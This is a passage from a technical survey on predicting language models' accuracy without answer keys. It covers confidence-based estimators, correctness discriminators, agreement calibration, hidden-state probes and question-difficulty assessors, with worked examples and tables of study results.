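| 90% | 77% | 83% | 90% | 33 |

A source of medium difficulty does best because no target is very far from it. The real shifts were probably not pure label shift, but estimates being pulled towards the source accuracy would also explain how correlations can be high while errors are large.

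Average difficulty can't be the only factor, since OlympiadBench was the best single source even though the models averaged only 26% on it. Mixing easy and hard benchmarks also worked better than using two of medium difficulty. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro suggest that a mixed source gives the classifier examples of both confident successes and uncertain failures. This would increase $m_1-m_0$ and so reduce the squeezing. The text-to-SQL company should therefore include some source datasets on which the model nearly always succeeds and some on which it usually fails.

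If the user knows that the shift is label shift, a correction like the one in the first section undoes the squeezing. The form Moreo describes subtracts $m_0$ from the average prediction and divides the result by $m_1-m_0$. In the example, $(0.644-0.32)/0.36$ gives the true accuracy of 90%. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro did not try this correction. The correction would make the estimate worse if the original predictions were already calibrated on the target.

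### Accurate averages from weak individual predictions

These errors were nearly unrelated to AUROC, which explained 0.5% of their variation with the easy and hard source and 9.7% with the middling one.

Suppose a classifier gives 50 answers a 0.6 probability of being correct, and 30 of them are. It gives another 50 a probability of 0.4, and 20 of those are correct. The classifier is wrong about many individual answers, and its AUROC is only 0.60. But the errors cancel in the average, so its mean prediction of 0.5 equals the true accuracy.

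When predictions are calibrated on the target, their average differs from the true accuracy only by chance. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) derive confidence intervals for this case in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. If each answer $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the variance of the number of right answers is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. This variance is 24 for the 100 answers in the example, so a 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate. With 10,000 similar answers, it would extend about 1 point.

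The intervals do not account for miscalibration. If every prediction were 10 points too high, the estimate would also be 10 points too high, but 10,000 answers would still give an interval of plus or minus 1 point around it.

### ATC against the richer classifier

ATC applied to the maximum entropy, the simplest method, had the lowest overall error, with a median of 8 points across all 385 source sets and nine models, compared with 13 for the random forest. The two tied at 9 points with the easy and hard source. With the middling source, the forest's error was 14 points and ATC's was 8. The forest did better for some models, including Phi-3.5-Mini, where its error with the easy and hard source was 3 points, compared with 6 for ATC.

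Of the 17 scores used with ATC, six gave a lower median error than the forest, three gave the same and eight gave a higher one. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forest, because its ten inputs left out the total entropy, one of the strongest signals. In a separate comparison across many classifier designs, the median error was 11 points with all 17 statistics and 14 with only these ten. Calibrating the classifier or weighting right and wrong answers equally made little difference.

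Memoli Buffa and Del Corro attribute the forest's larger errors to overfitting the source. The squeezing described above may also affect ATC less. In the example with a source accuracy of 50%, ATC's estimate is the share of answers with low entropy. On the target with 90% accuracy, that share is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$, so ATC's estimate is 16 points too low, compared with 26 points for the averaged predictions.

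ATC's stronger response to a shift is a disadvantage when the predictions stay calibrated. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated this case by drawing confidence scores and making each prediction correct with probability equal to its score. As they changed the mix of scores, true accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. Average confidence still matched true accuracy on average, but ATC's estimates fell too far. Which method is better therefore depends on the shift.

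### Open-ended conversations

Most requests to chatbots have no single correct answer. For these, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a random forest to predict the score from 1 to 10 that another language model, GPT-5.4-Mini, gave each answer. They used WildBench, a collection of real users' requests in 11 categories. They trained on ten categories, estimated the average score in the eleventh, and repeated this until each category had been left out once.

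| Evaluated model | Correlation with the judge's category scores |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.22 |

Only the first four correlations are distinguishable from zero. With 11 categories, even the highest has a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.98. The Ministral models had below-average errors on the mathematics benchmarks, but this did not guarantee good results here.

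These correlations concern relative scores only. Before calculating them, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro centred each estimate by subtracting the mean of the ten training categories. This is reasonable because leaving out a low-scoring category raises that mean, and leaving out a high-scoring one lowers it. If the overall average is 7, leaving out a category that scores 5 raises the training mean to 7.2, and leaving out one that scores 9 lowers it to 6.8. A predictor that returned only the training mean would therefore rank the categories in exactly the reverse order. But after centring, the results can't show how close the estimates were to the judge's scores. They show that a developer could find the weakest categories for some models, but they don't show that the developer could check whether a category averages at least 7.

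Answer length does not explain the strongest results. For Phi-3.5-Mini, length alone had a correlation of 0.13, and adding it to the other features left the correlation at 0.91. The type of request may explain more. For Phi-3.5-Mini and both Gemma models, the study reports that categories with higher average entropy, meaning more uncertain answers, tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94. In mathematics, however, high entropy was usually a sign of error. Perhaps the judge scored creative requests, which have many acceptable wordings, higher than technical ones. If so, entropy partly reflects the kind of request and might miss a decline in the model's answers to one kind.

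### Upper and lower bounds from correctness discriminators

A classifier can also take the text of the question and answer as input. In *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators*, Yao and Koller (2023) trained five such classifiers, called discriminators, to label each output of another model as correct or incorrect. The upper bound on the model's accuracy is the share of outputs that at least one discriminator labels correct, and the lower bound is the share that all five label correct. If 80 of 100 outputs are labeled correct by at least one discriminator and 50 by all five, the bounds are 80% and 50%.

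The evaluated model was T5-base, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned separately for each task. By the end of training it made almost no mistakes on its training data, so the negative examples were wrong outputs from earlier in training. The table shows six of the ten test sets, with discriminators also built from T5-base. CFQ resembles the text-to-SQL company's task because the model turns questions into database queries. CFQ's two test sets combine familiar elements in new ways.

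| Test set | True accuracy | Bounds | Error of the midpoint (points) | Error of ATC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, first split | 57.8% | 56.0% to 70.0% | 5.2 | 15.2 |
| CFQ, second split | 22.9% | 22.4% to 36.1% | 6.4 | 34.0 |
| COGS (sentences to logical formulas) | 91.4% | 90.2% to 92.1% | 0.3 | 8.6 |
| Word classes in COGS sentences | 85.7% | 86.2% to 87.9% | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| Word classes in the Brown corpus | 61.0% | 37.8% to 86.2% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
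| Parse trees for *Wall Street Journal* text | 37.6% | 24.6% to 64.2% | 6.8 | 3.6 |

The true accuracy fell within the bounds on nine of the ten test sets, and on eight when the discriminators used RoBERTa, another small model. Across all ten, the midpoint of the T5 bounds had an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 9.5 for ATC. But some of the bounds are too wide to be of much use. They also have no stated probability of containing the true accuracy, because their width reflects only how much the five discriminators disagree. On the word classes in COGS sentences, the discriminators nearly always agreed and the bounds were slightly too high. If all five had learned the same wrong rule, the bounds could be narrow and far from the true accuracy.

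A user also needs wrong outputs from partly trained versions of the evaluated model, which providers of closed models would not normally supply. Training the discriminators took about ten times as long as training T5 alone.

### Calibrating without any answer key

All these methods need marked answers from the source. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) instead ask a model each question twice and use whether the two answers match in place of the marks. They then fit a step function that converts a confidence score into a chance of agreement, which never decreases as the score rises. The model needs to answer later questions only once.

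The tests covered nine reasoning models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. Some tests applied the calibrated scores to other languages or datasets. The table gives calibration error in percentage points, measured against correct answers. These figures are also approximate upper limits on the average error of a dataset-level estimate, by the inequality from the first section.

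| Confidence score | Same data, mathematics | Same data, factual questions | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New factual dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 10.2 | 29.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 4.5 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| Score learned from hidden states, recalibrated | 4.6 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 3.7 | 14.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

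Recalibrating the token probabilities more than halved the error when the questions came from the same dataset, but increased it when they came from a different mathematics dataset. The two datasets differ in difficulty (the models averaged 91% on GSM8K and 78% on PolyMath), and Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement changed with the dataset. The learned score was less affected by the change, but its error still doubled. Zollo and colleagues prove that their method becomes calibrated to agreement as the number of questions grows, but this guarantee does not cover correctness and does not hold when the data change.

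The method needs no answer key, so a user who has the target questions can avoid the change of data by asking the model each of them twice. The step function preserves the average, so the dataset-level estimate for those questions is the fraction of them on which the model's two answers agree. That estimate is too high whenever a model repeats a mistake, as the text-to-SQL model might do with refunds at Company B.

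## Probes on a model's hidden states

A language model computes its output probabilities by passing each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of a few thousand numbers called a *hidden state*. A *probe* uses a hidden state to predict whether the model's answer is right. It might detect mistakes that the output probabilities don't reveal, such as a wrong query that the text-to-SQL model writes confidently every time.

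### Training a probe

The developer runs the model on labelled source questions, saves the hidden state at one layer and one token for each question, and marks the answers. The simplest probe then needs only two averages, $\mu_{\text{right}}$ for the hidden states that go with right answers and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ for the others. The difference between them is a direction,

$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},$$

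and the score of a new hidden state $h$ is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

$$s(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new hidden state of (4, 2) scores $(1.5\times3+1\times4)/5=1.7$, so it looks like a right answer, while (2, 0) scores −1.1 and looks like a wrong one.

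This *difference-of-means* probe does not account for how the numbers vary together. Logistic regression does, and it also outputs probabilities, but it is still linear. A small neural network (MLP) can also learn non-linear combinations.

A probe can read the hidden state before or after the model answers. Reading it at the last token of the question avoids generating an answer, but the probe gives the same score to every answer the model might write. Probes that read the answer are usually more accurate on data like their training data. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared the two kinds of probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On three datasets, probes at the end of the question had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82. Probes at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital, had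 AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95.

### From trivia to other questions

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to test difference-of-means probes that read only the question. They chose the layer and computed the direction on TriviaQA, then applied both unchanged to five other datasets. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence, given as a percentage, and with an assessor, a classifier whose only input is an *embedding* (a numerical representation) of the question's text.

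The table gives the probe's AUROC, averaged over the six models, and its gain over the better alternative for each model. The assessor is a logistic regression. The gains come from the paper's results table, which doesn't match the ranges in the paper's text.

| Test dataset | Probe's AUROC | Average gain | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (the source) | 0.78 | −0.03 | −0.06 to +0.07 |
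| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | +0.09 | +0.06 to +0.12 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | +0.15 | +0.07 to +0.22 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | +0.22 | −0.08 to +0.35 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | +0.04 | −0.04 to +0.11 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.56 | −0.02 | −0.10 to +0.02 |

The logistic regression assessor beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models. An assessor made of decision trees beat the probe for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11, but did even worse than the logistic regression on the other factual datasets. Apparently the embeddings let a classifier learn which trivia topics a model is good at, but this helps little with questions about cities or birth years.

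Some of the gains are over a weak baseline. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was no better than guessing on four of the six datasets. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had stated confidence that beat the probe on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84. The comparison also leaves out the probabilities of the model's answers, because the goal was to predict success before the model answers.

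On GSM8K, no method had an AUROC above about 0.60 for any model. Training on more trivia questions would not have helped, because 2,560 examples gave about the same results as 48,540. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, where guessing apparently gives 50%. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on word problems, but the TriviaQA direction doesn't capture it.

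### Is there a general signal of correctness?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take their results as evidence for a general direction of factual correctness. Orgad and colleagues had earlier reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained linear probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the lowest logit (raw output score) among the answer's tokens.

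Two choices in this test favoured the probes, and a user without labels could make neither. Orgad and colleagues picked the layer and token using the target's labels, and they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed ranking still contains a signal. The probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or applying common sense, and Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness.

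Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, also found that a probe trained on a single dataset transferred badly. On Llama-2-7B-chat, a logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, correctly classified 82% of TruthfulQA answers but only 54% of answers in eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on three new kinds. Accuracy rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with difference of means, compared with 65% for asking the model whether an answer was correct and 61% for a threshold on the answer's probability. The variety of the training data mattered far more than the quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

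However, the probes scored answers that Liu and colleagues supplied, and many of the wrong ones came from GPT-4 or from the other options in multiple-choice questions. Such errors may be easier to detect than the model's own. The 54% accuracy is also ambiguous because it depends on a fixed cut-off. If the scores on a new dataset were all too high or all too low, accuracy would be close to 50% even if the probe ranked the answers well.

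*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write long chains of reasoning and often reach several intermediate answers. Small probes were trained to predict whether each intermediate answer was right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH, and one trained on MATH had 0.83 on GSM8K. A probe trained on logic puzzles had 0.77 and 0.74 on the same two datasets, but across six models the AUROC of such probes ranged from 0.61 to 0.89. Transfer within mathematics wasn't always reliable either. For QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K.

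These studies use different models, baselines and degrees of shift. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes under common conditions to test how much the setting matters. They measured how much average answer quality rises as the least trusted answers are removed, on a scale where random removal scores 0 and perfect removal scores 1. Like AUROC, this score depends only on how the answers are ranked. The table gives results for an MLP probe on a middle layer, on three datasets with short answers.

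| What the probe was trained on | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, including some of the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset of the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets of a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset of a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No probe: probability of the whole answer | 0.57 | 0.64 |

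A trained method beat the probability the model assigned to its answer in only one of 88 comparisons, which covered 11 methods, two models and four degrees of shift. That method scored 0.59, against 0.57 for the probability alone, and it also uses the probability. The probability was useless on long answers and summaries, and no trained method scored above 0.12 there on new data.

Several design choices that barely affected results on the source made a large difference elsewhere. Reading the last layer instead of a middle one lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.52 on the source's test data, but from 0.25 to −0.05 on a different task. Reading only the last token of the answer, instead of averaging over all of them, lowered the score by 0.01 on the source and by 0.16 on a different task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, likewise found that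 truth directions depend on the layer, emerging earlier for factual tasks than for reasoning, and that they change with the instructions in the prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe used layer 76, which was best on TriviaQA. The best layer for arithmetic was 32, with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.84 at layer 76.

### Removing shortcuts from the labels

A probe may fail on new data because it has learned a shortcut. If right answers in the source data tend to be short, for example, a probe can do well there by detecting length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by changing what the probe predicts. They add the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers, and the probe predicts whether that word is accurate. "True" after a right answer and "False" after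 a wrong answer both count as accurate. Since every answer can appear with either word, its length alone does not predict the label. To score a new answer, a user can add "True" and read the predicted probability that the word is accurate.

The probes were trained on TriviaQA with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and tested on two other factual datasets, HaluEval and PopQA. The table gives AUROCs. The ordinary probe is an MLP that takes the hidden state at the end of the answer and directly predicts whether the answer is right.

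| Evaluated model | Test dataset | MLP, agreement labels | Best linear probe, agreement labels | MLP, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
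| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe was better on TriviaQA and worse on both new datasets, as one would expect if it had learned shortcuts. Qwen on PopQA is an exception, and a plain difference of means did best there. The models often replied to PopQA questions with a request to clarify the person or place, and the automatic marking counted these replies as errors. This can't fully explain the exception, though, because Llama gave such replies even more often than Qwen, and Llama's probe still transferred.

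The new labels still allow some shortcuts. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe can then be right 70% of the time from length and the added word alone, by predicting agreement only for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False". An MLP can learn this rule but a linear probe can't, so part of the MLP's advantage could come from the shortcut the labels were meant to remove, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that the two kinds of probe read different tokens. Adding "True" may prompt the model to check the answer, which could improve transfer whatever the labels are.

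Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached the opposite conclusion about non-linear probes. Using supplied pairs of true and false answers and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found that a regularised logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.95, matched or beat twelve probes with more elaborate designs. They suggest that complex probes often look better only because the linear probes they are compared with are poorly estimated. Bhandari and colleagues checked this by giving their linear probes up to 1.2 million training examples. The extra data helped, but the MLP still did better on TriviaQA. The results may differ because of the task, since it is harder for a linear probe to detect whether an answer agrees with an added word than whether a supplied answer is true.

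### Whether the explanations are compatible

Lee and colleagues also report that the directions for different datasets are close to orthogonal (at right angles), and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same for most of their smaller datasets. This doesn't rule out a general signal, because directions can share a component and still be nearly orthogonal. Suppose the direction for dataset $k$ is $w_k=c+u_k$, where $c$ is common to all datasets, $u_k$ is specific to one, and all these parts are orthogonal to each other. If $c$ has length 1 and each $u_k$ has length 3, the cosine between two datasets' directions is $1/(1+9)=0.1$, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical.

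A probe trained on one such dataset has a cosine of 0.32 with $c$. Averaging the directions of 41 datasets leaves $c$ unchanged but shrinks the dataset-specific part to $3/\sqrt{41}=0.47$, which raises the cosine to 0.91. This would explain why Liu and colleagues gained much more from using a variety of datasets than from adding examples to each one. Shortcuts such as answer length would belong to $u_k$, so removing them should also help by shrinking the dataset-specific part.

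The common part may be little more than the model's confidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions the model answered with "I don't know" scored low along their direction, and they suggest that the direction might represent confidence. If so, a probe could outperform predictors that see only the question and still add no information beyond the model's output probabilities, which would reconcile their results with those of Orgad and colleagues.

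To show that the common signal is more than confidence, a probe trained on varied data would have to beat the output probabilities on the model's own answers to new tasks. Liu and colleagues' probes beat them, but on supplied answers. Bhandari and colleagues didn't make the comparison. Stacey and colleagues came closest to this test, and their MLP did worse than the answer's probability on short answers, even after training on several other datasets. They also found that linear probes still worked well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the hidden state still contains the information, but the relation between the two changes between datasets. This is concept shift, as described in the first section. The evidence so far supports a weak common signal that largely duplicates confidence on short factual answers. It is less clear what the signal adds for long reasoning, where the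 output probabilities are a weaker guide.

### Good rankings, wrong averages

A probe that transfers well by AUROC may still give a poor estimate of the model's accuracy on a dataset. In the two-dimensional example, the hidden states (4, 2) and (2, 0) scored 1.7 and −1.1. Suppose a different question format lowers the first number of every hidden state by 3. Both scores then fall by $3\times3/5=1.8$, to −0.1 and −2.9. Their order is the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But both scores are now below zero, so the probe labels both answers as wrong.

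The same thing happens with probabilities. A probe might give every right answer a probability of 0.8 and every wrong one 0.3. On a dataset with 60% accuracy, the average is $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=60\%$, which is correct. If a shift lowers the log-odds of every prediction by 2, the probabilities become 0.35 and 0.05. The AUROC is still 1, but the estimated accuracy is 23%.

In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results for Ministral 8B, for example, the TriviaQA direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on the cities dataset. But with a cut-off chosen on TriviaQA, it classified exactly 50.0% of cases correctly, compared with 77.4% for a probe trained on cities. The 50.0% appears to be the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong answers. If so, nearly all the questions must have fallen on the same side of the cut-off, and the share above it would give an estimated accuracy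 of about 0% or 100%. The six models' true accuracies on this dataset were between 46% and 80%, so the estimate would have been off by at least about 20 points.

A change in difficulty can also make a probe poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues' logic probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.81 on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, but its calibration error was 31 percentage points. About 44% of the intermediate answers in its training data were right, compared with only about 12% on the AIME, judging from the accuracy, precision and recall reported for another probe. If the probe's predictions were too high throughout, they averaged about 43%, close to the 44% accuracy in its training data. The test had only 30 problems, so these numbers are rough.

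*Pause and Reflect* (2026) separates the effect of harder questions from the effect of changes in the scores, although its scores don't come from hidden states. Its method lets a reasoning model answer only when the estimated risk of error is low enough. When the cut-off came from the easier of two datasets, two models made several times as many errors on the harder one as the method was supposed to allow. This was partly because the models were wrong more often and partly because the scores behaved differently, and neither cause dominated overall. A model that was about equally accurate on both datasets stayed close to the intended error rate whichever dataset the cut-off came from.

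## Predictors that read only the question's text

An assessor takes in features of a question, such as its wording, its length or a rating of the knowledge it requires, and outputs the probability that one particular model will answer correctly. Once trained, the assessor can make predictions without running that model, whereas a probe needs the model to read each target question.

To train an assessor, a developer runs the evaluated model on labelled source questions, marks the answers, and fits a classifier that predicts the marks from the questions' features. This can work because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of question. Suppose the text-to-SQL model is right on 95% of source questions that need one database table and 40% of those that need four. If 200 of a company's 1,000 questions need one table and 800 need four, the assessor forecasts an accuracy of $0.2\times95+0.8\times40=51\%$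 before the model answers any of them.

Such a forecast takes little compute, and the model's misplaced confidence can't distort it. But it also doesn't depend on anything the model does, so it stays at 51% even if a new prompt makes the queries much better or much worse.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built assessors for 15 models, from the small and old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published a later version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The 2025 preprint describes the method in four steps.

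The first is a set of 18 written rubrics, each for rating one demand of a question from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

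The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, so level 4 means one in a thousand. The examples don't always fit this rule, so the levels are better understood as ratings than as measured success rates. For example, Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for a well-known puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away, though most schoolchildren can solve it.

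In the second step, GPT-4o applies the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which gives almost 290,000 ratings. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

The third step is to run the evaluated model on all the questions and mark its answers. The fourth step is to train a random forest to predict success from the 19 numbers. Each model gets its own forest, which takes about four seconds to train.

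The questions were cleaner than a user's would be. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions and dropped more than a quarter, mostly because GPT-4o flagged the question as ambiguous or subjective or the answer key as wrong, or because two automatic markers disagreed about an answer. Neither the answer-key check nor the marker comparison can be run on a target task that has no answer key.

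### Held-out tasks and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues compared the demand ratings with two assessors that use the question's text directly. One averages GloVe embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, and feeds the average to a random forest. The other is LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success. Fine-tuning took about 300 GPU hours for each evaluated model.

The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

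| Test questions | Measure | Demand ratings | GloVe embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Held-out tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Held-out benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 3.7 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned LLaMA ranked questions equally well. On held-out benchmarks, the ratings were better at both ranking and calibration, though the difference in ranking was small for models trained to reason at length. For o1, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 1.5 points, compared with 0.70 and 9.5 points for the fine-tuned LLaMA.

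If an assessor's calibration error is 3.7 points, its estimate of average accuracy on the same set of answers is off by at most 3.7 points. But Zhou and colleagues report one figure per model, so they probably pooled the held-out benchmarks, in which case overestimates on one could offset underestimates on another. Suppose an assessor gives every question a probability of 0.6, and the model's accuracy is 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another of equal size. The pooled calibration error is zero, but the estimate for each benchmark is off by 30 points.

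Pooling might also explain why GloVe's AUROC fell to about 0.4 for GPT-4o and o1, which is worse than guessing. As with the chatbot categories in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's test, holding out an easy benchmark lowers the average success rate in the training data. An assessor that has learned nothing useful will therefore tend to predict less success on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. GloVe's forecasts may have been uninformative on new benchmarks rather than misleading.

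### How much of a benchmark a user can accept

Some users want to know which questions they can safely give to the model, and will send the rest to a person. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) scores each pairing of a model with an assessor by the largest share of questions a user could give to the model while keeping the error rate on those questions within a set tolerance.

Suppose an assessor predicts a model's chances of answering ten questions correctly as 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.40, and the model gets the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth wrong. If the user accepts the first seven answers, one of the seven is wrong, an error rate of 14%. Accepting the eighth as well raises the rate to 25%. At a tolerance of 20%, the user can therefore accept at most 70% of the answers. At a tolerance of 10%, the user can accept only 40%, because accepting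 more than the first four gives an error rate of at least 14%.

Like AUROC, this measure depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it is unaffected by the gap between the example's average forecast of 72% and the model's accuracy of 60%. Finding the right cut-off also takes labels. A user without labels would have to reuse a cut-off from the source, such as 0.70. If every forecast on the target were 0.1 higher, eight questions would pass that cut-off and the error rate would be 25%, although the acceptable share would still be 70%.

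Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 assessors for each of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, each assessor combining one of four text embeddings with one of three classifiers. Even on other MMLU-Pro questions, most assessors performed about as well as guessing, and only a few had AUROCs near 0.7. The most accurate model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so at an error tolerance of 20% an assessor had to screen out only some of its failures. The acceptable share dropped sharply at a tolerance of 10% and was close to zero below 5% for every pairing of model and assessor.

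They then tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of demanding reasoning tasks, for the 38 models with results on both benchmarks. The acceptable shares were lower, with the largest drop in calibration. The best pairings also changed, so the best assessor on MMLU-Pro was not necessarily a good one for the new questions.

### Difficulty and topic

General ratings of difficulty should transfer better than topics because a topic often predicts success only because it correlates with difficulty. Suppose the source contains law questions from a hard professional exam, of which the model gets 40% right, and easy history questions, of which it gets 90% right. If the target consists of easy law questions, an assessor that uses topic will forecast 40%, while one that uses difficulty will forecast 90%. Difficulty ratings also give better overlap between source and target. The source may have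 no questions on a new subject, but it probably has some that need the same level of reasoning.

The results mostly support this. From familiar tasks to held-out benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.09 with demand ratings, 0.15 with the fine-tuned LLaMA and 0.33 with GloVe. Zhou and colleagues also trained a random forest on only six of the ratings, one of which concerned a field of knowledge (mathematics, logic and computing). Its AUROC was 0.03 lower than with the full set on familiar tasks, but less than 0.01 lower on held-out benchmarks. The omitted ratings, which include the other four fields of knowledge, therefore helped more on familiar tasks than on held-out benchmarks.

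GloVe's good result on familiar tasks may come largely from identifying which benchmark a question belongs to. If a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another of the same size, an assessor that only distinguishes between the two benchmarks has an AUROC of 0.81. This would explain why embeddings did much better on a mixture of 20 benchmarks than within MMLU-Pro alone, and why their advantage vanished on benchmarks that weren't in the training data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' embedding-based assessor fits the same pattern, since it beat the probe on trivia but did badly on cities and birth years.

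PredictaBoard also contains some direct signs that an assessor relied on a shortcut. Pacchiardi and colleagues examined the questions where a leading assessor's predictions for one version of GPT-4o were most wrong. The assessor predicted failure on very long questions, many of them about law or engineering, that the model got right, and success on short questions that the model got wrong. The researchers attribute these errors to the model's unpredictability, but the same pattern would appear if the assessor had learned that long legal questions are usually hard and applied this too broadly.

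However, the demand ratings' success on held-out benchmarks comes partly from simple facts, such as how many options a question has, rather than from topic or depth of reasoning. A forest that used only unusualness, time needed and unguessability had an AUROC of 0.64 on these benchmarks. For GPT-4o it reached 0.74, the same as the fine-tuned LLaMA.

The comparison also does not separate the effect of using demand ratings from the effect of using a stronger model to process the question. GPT-4o produced the ratings, and it captures far more of a question's meaning than an average of word embeddings does. Testing a single overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o would have shown how much the 18 separate scales add, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this.

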